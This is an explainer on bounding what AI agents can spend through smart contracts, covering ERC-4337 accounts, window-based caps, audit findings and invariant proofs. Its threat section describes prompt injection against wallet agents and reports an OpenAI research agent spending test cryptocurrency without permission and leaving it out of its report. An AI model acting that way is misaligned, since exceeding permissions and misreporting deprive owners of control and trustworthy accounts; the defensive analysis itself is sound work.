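# Formal verification and access-control review of smart-contract spending limits for AI agents

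## Spending limits in smart contracts and the agents they constrain

A spending limit for an AI agent is a cap, enforced by a program on a blockchain, on what the agent may pay out in one action or over a period such as a day. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and nobody can reverse a payment once they have settled it. The agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that proposes or signs payments; the owner is the person or organisation whose money it spends. Owners want agents to buy data or move savings between investments without asking each time, and they want to know beforehand the most that this can cost them. The cap tells them only if the program works as they expect. Two methods help them check this. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written requirement, and access-control review establishes who can call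 each of its functions and what each call does.

### Contracts, tokens and accounts

Most smart-contract vocabulary comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. A smart contract is one of these programs. It has its own address, balance and stored data, and other parties use it by calling its functions. A simple one might hold ten ether (Ethereum's own currency) and release it to a specified address after 1 January.

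Most other money on Ethereum takes the form of tokens, such as coins pegged to the dollar. Each token is also a contract, which records how many tokens each holder has. To transfer 80 tokens to a seller, the holder calls `transfer(seller, 80)` on that contract, which subtracts 80 from the holder's balance and adds 80 to the seller's. The holder can also approve later withdrawals. Under the common token standard ERC-20, `approve(exchange, 500)` moves no tokens immediately but permits the exchange to withdraw up to 500 at any later time. Neither call sends any ether, so a limit that counts only ether would record a payment of zero.

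An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and whoever holds it has full control of the account. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a contract, so its code can set conditions, such as requiring two of three signatures for any payment above 1,000 dollars. Owners can extend the account with modules, which are separate contracts that add rules or powers. For example, a module might let a bookkeeper withdraw 200 tokens a week. The owner can also register a session key, a signing key with restricted permissions, such as one valid only for trades on a single exchange until Friday.

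The last of these, delegatecall, is the most dangerous. An ordinary call runs another contract's code on that contract's data, while a delegatecall runs the other contract's code on the caller's data, with the caller's balance and address. Suppose a smart account stores its owner's address in its first storage slot and makes a delegatecall to a helper contract that splits one payment into ten. If the helper's code also overwrites the first storage slot, it changes who owns the account.

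### Why the agent counts as an adversary

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares blockchain transactions with ordinary calls to a web service. A wrong answer from a weather service does little harm, and the caller can ask again, but a wrong transaction cannot be reversed. Web services also issue keys with a narrow scope, whereas anyone who holds a blockchain key controls the account.

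Spending with such a key can go wrong in several ways. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or a tool's description, and the model follows them as if they came from the owner. Researchers have tried this on agents with wallets, and the results are covered in the discussion of trades. The agent may also invent an address or misplace a decimal point. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, a hundred correct payments do not guarantee that the next one will be correct. A thief may copy the key, in which case the model's good behaviour offers no protection. An agent may also spend without permission. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent used test cryptocurrency and omitted the spending from its report.

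A contract cannot distinguish these cases, because each reaches it as a valid signature over some bytes. The usual assumption in security work is therefore the worst case, in which the agent may attempt any call its permissions allow, with any arguments and in any order, and may collude with whoever receives the money. This assumption also covers failures in the systems the agent relies on. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent may depend on a model supplier, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, so checking whether the owner authorised the first step is no longer enough.

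A worst-case bound on losses does not require predicting how the model will behave under attack, as an estimate of expected loss would. However, the bound does not measure expected loss, and most agents will lose far less than the worst case. A cap tight enough to guard against a thief may also be too tight for useful work. Gong calls operating within such limits "bounded autonomy" and treats it as what makes delegation economically useful, because an owner can safely hand over more kinds of action when each has a known ceiling.

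### Four places to put the limit

An owner can write an agent's spending limit into its instructions or into a smart contract, have an off-chain service check each payment, or keep only a small balance in the agent's wallet.

| Where the limit sits | What it relies on | What a hostile agent can take |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The model's obedience, on every run and whatever text it reads | Everything its key can move |
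| An off-chain policy service | The operator's software, staff and signing keys; no second key that bypasses the service | The cap, for as long as the service works properly |
| A smart contract | The contract's code and settings, and the chain that runs it | The cap, plus whatever leaves by paths the code fails to count |
| A separate wallet with a small balance | The owner's restraint in refilling it; no route from that wallet into the main account | The whole balance, possibly in one payment |

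Instructions are still worth writing. They can include conditions that no contract can check, such as "buy only data we do not already have", and they prevent some honest mistakes, but they offer no protection against a hostile agent.

A policy service constrains the agent, which cannot complete a signature without it. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions*, which follows the company's announcement, describes an arrangement in which several parties hold pieces of the signing key and must act jointly, while Cobo's infrastructure enforces a set of permitted actions that expires when the task ends. Such a service can use invoices or fraud scores that a contract cannot access, and its operator can change a rule within minutes. However, the owner cannot inspect the rule on the chain. Splitting the key makes it harder to steal but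 does not show that the software compares the right amount with the right cap.

The small wallet is the crudest option and the easiest to reason about. TON, another blockchain, offers a ready-made version. According to TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, each agent gets its own wallet contract, which stores the owner's address and the agent's public key. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key or set it to zero. Until then, the agent has complete control of the wallet's funds, and TON warns that it could spend the entire balance before the owner reacts. The wallet needs no spending counter, which removes a possible source of errors, but unspent deposits accumulate. If the owner adds 50 every Monday and the agent spends nothing for four weeks, a single payment can then take 200. A contract with a cap of 50 a week and no carry-over would still limit that payment to 50.

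Even this bound depends on the wallet contract's code, because a flaw could let an outsider take the balance or stop the owner from withdrawing it. In June 2026, TON still labelled the contracts a developer preview without a completed audit and recommended a test network for experiments. The late July version of TON's *Security audits* listed reports on the blockchain itself, a client library and the virtual machine, but none on the agentic wallets.

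These options work well together, and a careful owner would use several. But only the contract offers a cap that renews automatically, applies regardless of what the agent decides, and is open to line-by-line review by outsiders.

### One payment through an ERC-4337 account

Most of what follows about smart accounts assumes ERC-4337, the Ethereum standard for operating them without a separate ordinary account. In June, *ERC-4337 reaches Final, Starknet private DeFi, Atomic cross-domain proofs, RLUSD goes multichain* (Alexandra, 2026) reported that the standard had moved from "Last Call" to "Final", the status of a finished specification. Lee (2026), in *ERC-4337*, cites about 1.22 billion operations from 62.9 million account addresses by mid-2026, but cautions that the number of addresses is not the number of people using them.

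Suppose an owner caps an agent's spending at 100 tokens a day and registers a session key for it, and the agent wants to pay a seller 80 tokens. Ethereum's *ERC-4337* specifies the following steps.

1. The agent fills in and signs a UserOperation, the standard's form for a request to a smart account. It names the account, carries a number that prevents replays, contains the call to make (here `transfer(seller, 80)` on the token contract) and sets the terms for gas, the fee for computation.
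2. The agent sends the form to a bundler, a party that packs operations from many accounts into one transaction. The bundler simulates the operation first and drops it if validation fails.
3. The bundler's transaction calls the EntryPoint, a shared contract through which the operations run. The EntryPoint calls `validateUserOp` on the account. The account's code checks the signature and makes sure that there is enough money for the gas. This is validation, and here the code can read which key signed, which contract the call goes to and what amount it contains.
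4. The EntryPoint calls the account a second time, and the account makes the transfer. This is execution. The code can check the amount just before the call goes out. It can also apply a post-condition, which compares the balance before and after and cancels the calls if too much has gone.
5. The EntryPoint returns the unused part of the gas money, less a possible penalty, and pays the fees to an address of the bundler's choosing.

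A contract can therefore enforce a spending limit during validation, or during execution either before or after the call. The bundler's simulation does not reliably enforce the limit, because the design allows anyone to act as a bundler, including a hostile agent submitting its own operations.

When an account checks its spending limit matters because the EntryPoint validates every operation in a bundle before it executes any. Suppose an account with a daily cap of 100 tokens compares each payment with the day's total during validation but updates the total only during execution. If the agent signs two payments of 80 tokens and puts them in one bundle, each passes validation against a total of zero. Both then execute, and the account spends 160 tokens. To enforce the cap, the account has to make the comparison and the update in the same phase.

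Execution is the natural phase for both, but the plain call no longer carries the signature, so the code needs another way to learn whether the agent or the owner signed. *Six mistakes in ERC-4337 smart accounts*, which the security firm Trail of Bits wrote after auditing dozens of such accounts, explains that storing the signer's address during validation and reading it back during execution is unsafe, because a later operation's validation can overwrite it in between. If the owner's operation came after the agent's in the same bundle, the code would mistake the agent's payment for the owner's and not count it toward the spending limit. Trail of Bits advises against writing any data during validation. ERC-4337 has an optional function, `executeUserOp`, that passes the whole operation to the account at execution, so the code can work out the signer again.

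OpenZeppelin's *Account Abstraction* explains that a companion standard, ERC-7562, also limits what validation code may do, because the chain's state can change between a bundler's simulation and the actual transaction. A dollar cap on a token with a changing price requires looking up that price in another contract, which is much better done during execution.

Unlike other spending limits, a gas limit must be checked during validation, because once validation succeeds the bundler receives its fee even if execution then fails and the calls are reverted. Trail of Bits warns that a bundler could inflate the gas terms if the signature did not cover them, and recommends both a signature over every field and conservative caps on the amounts. If the agent is the signer, only the caps help, because the agent can sign very high gas terms, submit the bundle itself and name its own address to receive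 the fees. A cap on token transfers, such as 100 a day, does not limit this loss. The account's own deposit stays untouched if a third party, called a paymaster, pays for the gas.

### Designs for delegated spending

ERC-4337 standardises how an operation is processed but leaves each account to define what a permission means. Lee lists both permission semantics and the combination of modules as outside the standard. Several designs address these gaps, and they differ mainly in whether the agent signs for the owner's account or withdraws money from it as an outside party.

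Safe's Allowance Module, an add-on for Safe smart accounts, takes the second approach. Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* explains the setup. The owner enables the module, registers the agent's address as a "delegate", and sets a token, an amount, a reset period and a starting delay, all of which can be done in one batch. The agent then uses its own account to request transfers through the module. Unlike a plain ERC-20 approval, which has a single running total, the module can hold either a one-time budget or one that renews automatically. A small allowance can add up quickly if the reset period is short. Candide's sample code, for example, grants one unit every three minutes, or 480 units a day. Within the limit, the delegate can send the tokens anywhere, so Candide suggests making the delegate a contract with further conditions.

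Coinbase's spend permissions work similarly. The owner signs a permission that names a spender, a token, an amount and a period, and a manager contract with authority over the account carries out the withdrawals. In both designs, the agent cannot sign for the owner's account, but the module or manager has authority over it that extends far beyond the agent's limit. An error in that contract can therefore lose the owner everything in the account.

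Session-key modules instead let the agent's key sign operations for the owner's own account, and the module compares each call with the permissions stored for that key. This suits an agent that must trade or lend as well as pay, but it gives a reviewer more to check, because each permitted function could let funds leave the account. Lee, who led the development of the Kernel smart account at the company ZeroDev, counts session keys among the "narrow but durable wins" of ERC-4337, useful where repeated signing had become the bottleneck. He lists fine-grained permissions among the capabilities that still lacked a convincing product in August 2026. In MetaMask's related delegation system, the owner signs a grant of authority with conditions, called caveats, and separate contracts check those conditions when the agent uses the grant.

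Two proposals would make such arrangements more uniform. *EIP-8130* (Hunter, 2025) proposes a common on-chain register in which every party that may act for an account has a scope, an expiry date and, optionally, a policy. ERC-8196, a proposed Ethereum standard, addresses AI agents directly. It requires a wallet to execute an agent's action only if the action complies with a policy the owner has defined. The policy lists permitted actions and contracts, validity dates, a maximum value per transaction and, optionally, a maximum per day.

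The June 2026 text of ERC-8196 has three gaps as a basis for a provable spending limit. An implementation without a daily cap would conform, and an agent could then repeat the largest permitted payment until the account was empty. Both maximums are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, and the proposal has no rule for tokens, whose transfers carry no ether. The proposal also describes the policy as the owner's but does not explicitly require `registerPolicy` to reject a call from the agent. A good implementer would close all three gaps, but a reviewer has to check that they are closed, even if the product is advertised as following the standard.

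### Three claims about a limit

An owner who relies on a contract to hold an agent to 100 tokens a day is relying on three separate claims.

The first property is that no more than the stated amount can leave the account in one action or one period, whatever calls the agent makes and in whatever order. This covers both the counter's arithmetic and any outflow the counter might miss, such as approvals and gas.

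The second is that the agent cannot change the bound. No sequence of calls available to the agent may raise the cap, shorten the period, reset the counter early or replace the code that reads them. Checking that `setLimit` rejects the agent's key is not enough, because smart accounts commonly have administrative functions that accept calls from the account itself. Trail of Bits mentions installing modules, changing the contracts that validate signatures, and upgrades. If the agent can make the account call itself, that call has the account's authority.

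The third claim is that the agent cannot gain permissions for itself or for an accomplice. This does not follow from the second claim. An agent that cannot change its cap of 100 might still find a way to install a new module. That module could pay out the rest of the account without checking the cap or the counter, while the cap stayed at 100 and the counter stayed correct.

A proof of the first claim usually assumes a fixed cap and fixed permissions, so it is valid only while the other two claims hold. Those two claims depend less on the first. For example, an agent that can never alter its permissions may still drain an account on the first day if the counter doesn't record the second call in a batch.

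### Tests, fuzzing, audits and proofs

Developers support such claims with four kinds of work. Testing runs the contract on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In fuzzing, a program generates many inputs, largely at random, and checks for violations. In an audit, specialists read the code for a limited time and report the flaws they find. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that the code meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do, for every input and state the specification covers.

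According to *Formal verification of smart contracts*, a page on Ethereum's website, the main difference between testing and formal verification is that a test can reveal a fault but cannot establish that none exists, because it gives no information about inputs outside the sample. Audits are similarly limited. TON notes in its list of audits that each report applies only to the scope and code version it identifies, and that none guarantees software without vulnerabilities.

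The methods differ in how they detect a contract that adds up payments correctly when they come one at a time, but reads only the first call in a batch. Tests with single payments of 99, 100 and 101 all pass. A fuzzer finds the fault if its author programmed it to generate batches. An experienced auditor will probably look for it, having seen it elsewhere. A verification tool will produce a counterexample, such as a batch of 1 and 500, if the specification covers everything that leaves the account during an operation. If the specification covers only the function for single payments, the tool will report a valid proof even though the contract still has the fault.

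## Stating the maximum loss per action and per period

The instruction "The agent can lose at most 100 USDC a day" is too vague to prove (USDC is a token pegged to the dollar). A day may run from midnight to midnight or cover any 24-hour period. The 100 USDC limit may apply to one key or to everything the agent can use. "Lose" may mean the money sent, or the money sent minus the value of what comes back. A contract can satisfy one reading and violate another, so the owner has to choose between them before anyone writes a specification.

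### Amounts, times and actions

Let aᵢ be the amount of a given token that leaves the account in the i-th action it carries out on the agent's authority, and let tᵢ be the time at which it leaves. A contract takes the time from the timestamp of the transaction's block, so all payments in one block have the same time.

The contract stores amounts as whole numbers of the token's smallest unit, so it is easy to set the wrong cap. USDC has six decimal places, so a cap of 100 USDC is stored as 100,000,000. An owner who enters 100 allows a hundredth of a cent, and an owner who assumes 18 decimal places, as ether has, allows 100 trillion USDC. Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, a guide to the Allowance Module, sets a limit of 1 USDC a day in its code but gives the limit as 10 in its closing sentence. A proof that the contract respects its stored cap would hold for either number,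 so it would not catch this kind of mistake.

Batches make "one action" ambiguous. Suppose an account has a cap of 40 USDC per action and the agent submits an operation containing ten transfers of 40 USDC each. If each call is an action, all ten pass and 400 USDC leaves. If the whole operation is one action, the account adds up the ten transfers and rejects them. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) treats the batch as the unit, and a guard checks the combined effect of all its calls on the wallet. This is the safer choice, because the agent decides how to divide a payment into calls. But the agent also decides how many operations to submit, so a per-action cap alone does not limit the total.

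### Four kinds of cap

With this notation, each common kind of spending limit becomes a condition on sums.

| Cap | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Per action, M | aᵢ ≤ M for every action i |
| Lifetime, B | a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B after every action n |
| Resetting window, L per period T, starting at s | For every k = 0, 1, 2, …, the sum of all aᵢ with s + kT ≤ tᵢ < s + (k+1)T is at most L |
| Rolling window, L per period T | For every time t, the sum of all aᵢ with t − T < tᵢ ≤ t is at most L |

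A per-action cap bounds the total if the owner also limits the number of actions. Biconomy, which makes smart-account software, gives a sample policy that limits a trading agent to 10 USDC per transaction, five uses, seven days and two chains. That allows 50 USDC on each chain, or 100 USDC in total if uses are counted separately on each chain.

A lifetime cap is the easiest to reason about, since the agent can never take more than B however long the owner is away. Once the agent has spent B, it can't spend more until the owner renews the cap. MetaMask offers both a lifetime permission, such as 50 USDC in total, and a periodic one that resets.

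Resetting windows are common because the contract needs to store only the cap, the period, the start of the current window and a running total. A rolling window needs a record of recent payments. Kova, a small wallet project, appends each payment to a list with its timestamp and adds up the entries from the last 86,400 seconds before allowing another. On a blockchain every stored entry costs gas, though a Tezos contract discussed in the next section enforces a rolling window.

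Product descriptions do not always use these terms precisely. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* mentions "rolling windows", but the documentation for Base, a Coinbase-backed network, defines the same contract's period as the time after which the used amount resets. The contract stores a start, an end and a total for the current period, so an owner should expect the worst case of a resetting window.

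### How much can leave in a given time

An agent with a spending limit of 100 USDC that resets daily at midnight can spend 200 USDC within seconds. It spends 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after, and neither day's total exceeds the limit. In general, a limit of L that resets every T allows up to 2L to be spent within one interval of length T.

For a longer interval of length t, the maximum loss depends on how many windows the interval can touch. An interval that starts just before a reset touches the end of one window and up to ⌈t/T⌉ more (t/T rounded up to a whole number). Each window allows a loss of L, so the total loss is at most L(⌈t/T⌉ + 1).

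For a rolling window of length T with limit L, an interval of length t can be divided into ⌈t/T⌉ pieces, none longer than T. Each piece can contain at most L, so the total is at most L⌈t/T⌉. This bound assumes that the interval includes only one of its two end points. Two payments of L exactly T apart are both valid, so an interval of length T that included both end points could contain 2L.

Suppose a thief copies an agent's key at 23:00 on Monday, with that day's limit unspent, and the owner revokes the key 60 hours later, at 11:00 on Thursday. If the limit is 100 USDC a day and resets at midnight, the thief can take 100 on each of the four days, for a total of 400. If the limit applies to a rolling 24-hour window, the thief can take 100 at 23:00 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, for a total of 300, because the owner revokes the key before the next 100 becomes available.

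The difference comes from when the theft happens. If the agent had turned hostile just as a window opened, the 60 hours would have touched only three windows, and the resetting contract would also have lost 300. An owner who cannot predict when a key will be stolen should plan for 400. The period of exposure also lasts until the chain processes the revocation, which may be some time after the owner sends it.

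A third design, the leaky bucket, keeps a running amount that rises with each payment and drains continuously at a rate of L/T. The contract rejects any payment that would take the amount above L. Over an interval t, it allows at most L for the initial burst plus Lt/T for what drains away. This design is easy to mistake for a rolling window. OpenZeppelin's *Lombard LBTC Rate Limits Audit* examined a leaky bucket in July 2026 that limits the creation of tokens rather than spending, but the arithmetic is the same. A code comment described the limit as the maximum amount within a window, but the auditors pointed out that a minter could use the full limit, wait for the bucket to drain and use it again, for a total of twice the limit over one window length. Lombard corrected the documentation and did not change the design.

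| Limit of 100 per 24 hours | General bound | Within 24 hours | Within 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting window | L(⌈t/T⌉ + 1) | 200 | 400 |
| Leaky bucket | L(1 + t/T) | 200 | 350 |
| Rolling window | L⌈t/T⌉ | 100 | 300 |

An owner who can tolerate a loss of 100 in any 24 hours, but has only a contract whose cap resets daily, can set the cap to 50. This also limits legitimate spending to 50 a day.

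Calendar months differ in length. In the spending permissions built into the Sui blockchain, for example, a monthly window that starts on 31 January renews on 28 February and then on 31 March. The formula still gives a valid bound if T is the shortest possible window, which is 28 days.

### A yearly limit on Starknet

Ready, a wallet company, wrote a contract for recurring payments on the Starknet blockchain, which OpenZeppelin (2026) audited on 23 and 24 February. The contract uses fixed windows of 365 days. A user first approves the contract to withdraw tokens, then sets a yearly cap and the start time of the first window. An operator, the role an agent would have, can then collect payments up to the cap.

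Because the windows are fixed, an operator with a cap of 1,200 tokens a year can collect 1,200 at the end of one window and another 1,200 at the start of the next. Each window also lasts 365 days, even in leap years, so a window that began on 1 January 2027 would renew on 1 January 2028 and then on 31 December 2028. Starknet's sequencer, which orders transactions and sets their timestamps, can slightly shift the boundary between windows, and the auditors accept this as an assumption.

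OpenZeppelin describes the total as resetting when a new interval begins. That is clear enough for a user, but a specification must also assign the boundary second to one window. The formula in the table above assigns it to the new one. In sample output from Base's documentation, one period ends at midnight on 31 January and the next begins one second later. If the stated end is exclusive, a payment at midnight belongs to neither period. One second rarely matters to the owner, but a verification tool will report a counterexample if the code and the specification disagree about it. The disagreement would matter a great deal if the code checked a payment against one window and recorded it in another.

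The audit found a larger gap than the one at the boundary. The contract resets the amount spent to zero whenever the user sets a new cap. An operator who sees a pending change from 100 to 50 can collect 100 before it takes effect and 50 after, for a total of 150 in a year when the user meant to lower the limit. Ready documented the risk in response. OpenZeppelin suggests disabling the old cap before setting the new one, but this helps only if the user checks between the two steps how much the operator has collected.

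The same thing happens when a cap goes up. A researcher's entry to an audit competition on Immunefi, a platform for reporting software flaws, described an earlier Lombard contract that reset the amount used to zero when an administrator raised the limit. With 9 of 10 units already used, raising the limit to 20 allowed a total of 29 in one window. To prevent both problems, the contract should change the cap without changing the running total.

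The yearly contract also does not count an immediate first payment, because the user makes it as a separate transfer. A user who pays 200 at the start and sets a cap of 1,200 can therefore spend 1,400 in the first window.

### Several limits at once

Many owners grant more than one permission, and the maximum loss then depends on whether the limits share a counter. If each limit has its own counter and any one of them can authorise a payment, the caps add up. Two session keys, each limited to 100 USDC a day, allow a total of 200 USDC a day, or 400 USDC in a short time if both are spent in full just before and just after a reset.

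An owner can easily grant a second limit by accident. Base's permission format includes a "salt", an arbitrary number that distinguishes permissions with otherwise identical terms. Coinbase's software generates the salt automatically, so a program that repeats a request after a network error may grant the same daily limit twice. Base's contract is also available on six main networks, and an owner who grants 100 USDC a day on each has allowed 600 USDC a day in total. OpenZeppelin offers a vault contract that issues any number of spending rights, each with its own budget for each coin, and anyone who presents a right can use it. A reviewer therefore has to add up every right the agent could obtain, including those the owner issued to someone else.

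Fees can also raise a cap. When a session key pays fees in the token it spends, Biconomy's software combines the spending limit and the maximum fee payment into one limit. For example, a spending limit of 100 USDC with a fee budget of 5 USDC becomes a limit of 105 USDC.

If every payment must satisfy all the limits, the tightest one sets the maximum loss. For example, a lifetime cap B combined with a daily cap L allows at most the smaller of B and L(⌈t/T⌉ + 1). *AESP* (Wang, 2026), by contrast, describes a policy engine for agents that approves a payment if any active policy permits it, and states that the most permissive matching policy determines the outcome. The engine keeps one running total per agent and asset, so policies with daily limits of 50 and 100 allow 100 altogether. If each policy had its own total, they would allow 150. In both cases, the limit of 50 does not restrain an agent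 that also qualifies under the other policy.

Wang's design also covers agents that delegate to other agents. A sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and each of its payments counts against the parent's total. The group therefore cannot spend more than the first agent could, however many sub-agents there are.

### Amount sent and value lost

All the formulas so far count units of a token. A cap of 0.05 ether is worth 100 dollars when ether costs 2,000 dollars and 200 dollars when it costs 4,000. Anyone proving a dollar cap has to assume that the price the contract looks up is right. Wang avoids conversion, so limits on different assets do not form one combined cap. Alchemy's *Session Key Supported Permissions* similarly describes separate limits for each ERC-20 token, the chain's own currency and gas.

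The amount sent can also differ from the amount received, because some tokens deduct a fee from each transfer. The account may send 100 and the seller receive 90. The first draft of Ghosh's system credited such payments at the intended amount, so a token's owner could take part of the money as a fee without the system recording a loss. After an independent audit found the flaw, the system credited only what the payee received, up to the intended amount. A spending limit that counts what leaves the account would not need this fix, because it would record the full 100.

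Trades make the difference much larger. An agent that buys ether with 100 USDC has sent 100 but may have lost only one dollar. If it sells the ether and repeats the trade nine times, it has sent 1,000 USDC and lost perhaps ten dollars. A cap on the amount sent still bounds the loss, since anything that comes back only reduces it. But a cap of 100 USDC a day would have stopped the agent after its first purchase. Ghosh instead measures the value lost across a batch, net of what comes back, and adds a budget for repeated small losses. The section on trades gives the formula.

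A limit on net spending is unsafe if it ignores where incoming money came from. Suppose a contract compares the account's USDC balance before and after a batch and allows a drop of up to 100. If the agent withdraws 500 USDC of the owner's savings from a lending service and pays 600 to an accomplice in the same batch, the balance drops by only 100, but the owner loses 600. For an agent that only makes payments, the contract should count all outgoing money and ignore incoming money.

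### A specification for one account

In the example below, an owner wants an agent to buy data with USDC on Base for a month, but not to trade. Sui's permissions are a useful model because their caps and start times are explicitly inclusive, their expiry times are explicitly exclusive, and they separate the right to spend from the right to change the settings. In the example, "the owner" means an operation that the owner signs.

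| Parameter | Value | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's key | One session key | The owner; the agent may revoke it but not replace it |
| Token | USDC on Base | Nobody |
| Cap per operation | 40 USDC | The owner |
| Cap per window | 100 USDC | The owner |
| Lifetime cap | 1,000 USDC | The owner |
| Window length | 86,400 seconds | Nobody |
| Start | 1 November 2026, 00:00 UTC | Nobody |
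| Expiry | 1 December 2026, 00:00 UTC | The owner |
| Window total and lifetime total | Zero at the start | Nobody directly; the contract updates them with each payment |

An agent operation is one that the agent's key authorises, including all its calls. A payment is the total USDC that leaves the account during an agent operation, without subtracting any USDC that comes in. The contract must satisfy the following properties for any sequence of operations.

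1. No payment exceeds the cap per operation.
2. No payment takes the window total above the window cap in force at that moment. Window k runs from the start plus 86,400k seconds, inclusive, to the start plus 86,400(k + 1) seconds, exclusive.
3. No payment takes the lifetime total above the lifetime cap in force at that moment.
4. The agent can pay nothing before the start, from the expiry onwards, or after a revocation.
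5. No agent operation reduces the account's balance of ether or any other token, or creates or increases an approval. A paymaster covers the gas.
6. Only the owner can change a parameter, except that the agent can revoke its own key. No change reduces either running total, and the window total returns to zero only when a new window begins.

If the caps stay the same, a thief who takes the key can spend at most 400 USDC in 60 hours. After more than nine days, the lifetime cap of 1,000 USDC is the tighter limit.

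The words "in force at that moment" matter for the proof because the owner can lower the window cap partway through a window. If the agent has spent 80 and the owner lowers the cap to 50, the total exceeds the cap although nobody has done anything wrong. The version above permits this state and prevents the agent from paying any more until the next window. If the requirement were simply that the window total never exceeds the window cap, a tool would report this state as a counterexample.

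Fixing the window length also prevents a change halfway through a window from moving its boundaries. Starknet's *Account Contract with Spending Limits* also fixes the period in its example account, where the owner chooses the reset time and nobody can change it afterwards. An owner who wants a different period must revoke the permission and grant a new one. The new permission has its own totals, so on the day of the change the agent could spend up to 100 USDC under the old permission and up to 100 USDC more under the new one.

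## Proving that the contract's counter keeps to the limit

The specification for the data-buying agent has six properties and three caps, which is a lot to start with, so the first proof uses the ten-line contract below. It has one token, one limit and one daily window. The contract is in pseudocode, but it would look much the same in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts.

```
 1  L = 100; S = 0; start = time of deployment; T = 86400
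 2  pay(to, a):
 3      require caller == agent
 4      k = (now - start) / T, rounded down
 5      if k >= 1: start = start + k*T; S = 0
 6      require S + a <= L
 7      S = S + a
 8      token.transfer(to, a)
 9  setLimit(newL):
10      require caller == owner; L = newL
```

L is the limit, S counts what the agent has spent in the current window, T is the window's length in seconds, and `now` is the block's timestamp. If the condition after a `require` is false, the call fails and changes nothing.

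### The invariant S ≤ L and its counterexample

The natural first property to prove is S ≤ L. It is an invariant if it holds at deployment and after every successful call. The agent and the owner can make infinitely many sequences of calls, but induction reduces the proof to three checks: S ≤ L holds at deployment, `pay` preserves it, and `setLimit` preserves it.

The counter starts within the limit, since 0 ≤ 100. A failed call to `pay` changes nothing. A successful call has passed the check on line 6, so S + a ≤ L. Line 7 then sets S to that sum, and `pay` never changes L, so S ≤ L still holds. This is true whether or not line 5 has reset the counter, because line 6 uses the current value of S.

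The check fails for `setLimit` in the harmless case that the data-buying agent's specification had to permit. If the agent has spent 80 and the owner lowers L from 100 to 50, S is still 80, so S ≤ L becomes false.

A developer could make the formula hold by changing the code, but the obvious changes make the contract worse. `setLimit` could reject any new limit below S. But if S is 40 and the owner tries to lower the limit to 40, the agent can block the change by spending 1 token first. The owner's call then fails, and the limit stays at 100. The code could instead reduce S to the new limit, but this has the same flaw as resetting the total when the cap changes. If the owner later restores the limit to 100, the agent can bring its spending in that window to 130.

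It is better to repair the specification, as in the data-buying example. The repaired version requires S ≤ L after every successful `pay` and allows S to fall only when a new window opens. Lines 5 to 7 guarantee both conditions, and `setLimit` doesn't change S.

Some tools work best with an invariant, which can be stated using a ghost variable, a variable that exists only in the proof. It uses no gas because the deployed contract doesn't contain it. Let H be the highest value that L has had since S last returned to zero. H starts at 100, is set to L whenever line 5 resets S, and rises to the new limit whenever the owner sets one above H. The repaired invariant is that S ≤ H and L ≤ H. After a payment, S ≤ L ≤ H, and `setLimit` never lowers H. In the counterexample, H stays at 100, so the invariant holds because 80 ≤ 100.

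### From the counter to the money

Without line 7, S stays at zero and S ≤ L still holds after every payment, but the agent can take 100 tokens any number of times. A tool would correctly report that the invariant holds, because the invariant only compares two numbers in the contract's storage, and neither has to depend on how many tokens the agent has taken.

It can also miss less obvious faults. Solidity normally cancels a calculation whose result is too large to store, but code inside an `unchecked` block skips that test to save gas, according to RareSkills, a training site for contract developers. Suppose lines 6 and 7 are in such a block, S is 80, and the agent asks to pay 2²⁵⁶ − 80 tokens. The sum wraps round to zero, so line 6 accepts it and line 7 sets S to zero. The transfer cannot succeed, because nobody has that many tokens, but some token contracts report a failed transfer by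 returning `false` instead of cancelling the call, and line 8 ignores the returned value. With such a token, the agent resets its counter without paying anyone, and S never exceeds L.

The proof therefore needs a second ghost, G, which adds up the tokens that actually leave the account. G should use the token contract's balances, since a ghost that copied the amounts in line 7 would repeat any mistake made there. It should also be an unbounded whole number, so that it can't wrap around.

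G must also track the windows independently of the contract. If it returned to zero whenever the contract reset S, a contract that reset S too early would pass. Suppose a developer writes `start = now` in line 5, so that each window begins with the first payment after the last one ended. The agent pays 1 token at 23:00 on Tuesday, which opens a window, then 99 at 22:00 on Wednesday and 100 more at 23:00, when the next window opens. S never goes above 100, but 199 tokens leave on Wednesday. A ghost that calculates the windows from the deployment time and the block timestamps catches this error.

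With G defined in this way, the theorem the owner needs is G ≤ S. More exactly, in the window that begins at `start`, the amount that has left is at most S, and nothing has yet left in any later window. The proof is again by induction:

1. At deployment nothing has left and S is zero.
2. If `pay` runs in the same window as the last payment, line 7 adds a to S and line 8 removes at most a from the account, so G ≤ S still holds.
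3. If `pay` runs in a later window, line 5 moves `start` to that window and sets S to zero. Block timestamps never go backwards and no payment has yet happened in that window, so G is zero as well. The rest is as in step 2.
4. `setLimit` changes neither S nor G.

Together with the repaired invariant, this gives G ≤ S ≤ H, so the money that leaves in any window is at most the highest limit in force since that window's first payment.

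The theorem is an inequality because the agent can pay the account itself, which raises S while no money leaves. Step 2 also assumes that the token charges the sender no fee on top of the transfer. With a 3 per cent fee, a transfer of 100 would take 103 from the account and G would exceed S. One can state this as an assumption or prove it from the token's code. RareSkills compares balances before and after a transfer to prove that, in Solmate's widely used ERC-20 implementation, the sender's balance falls by exactly the amount sent, unless sender and receiver are the same address.

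The ten lines contain only one way for tokens to leave. A real account has more, such as approvals, and the proof of G ≤ S must cover each of them.

### How the tools search for a proof

Most automatic tools rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. The tool turns each path through a function into constraints and adds the opposite of the desired property as another constraint. The solver then searches for values that satisfy them all.

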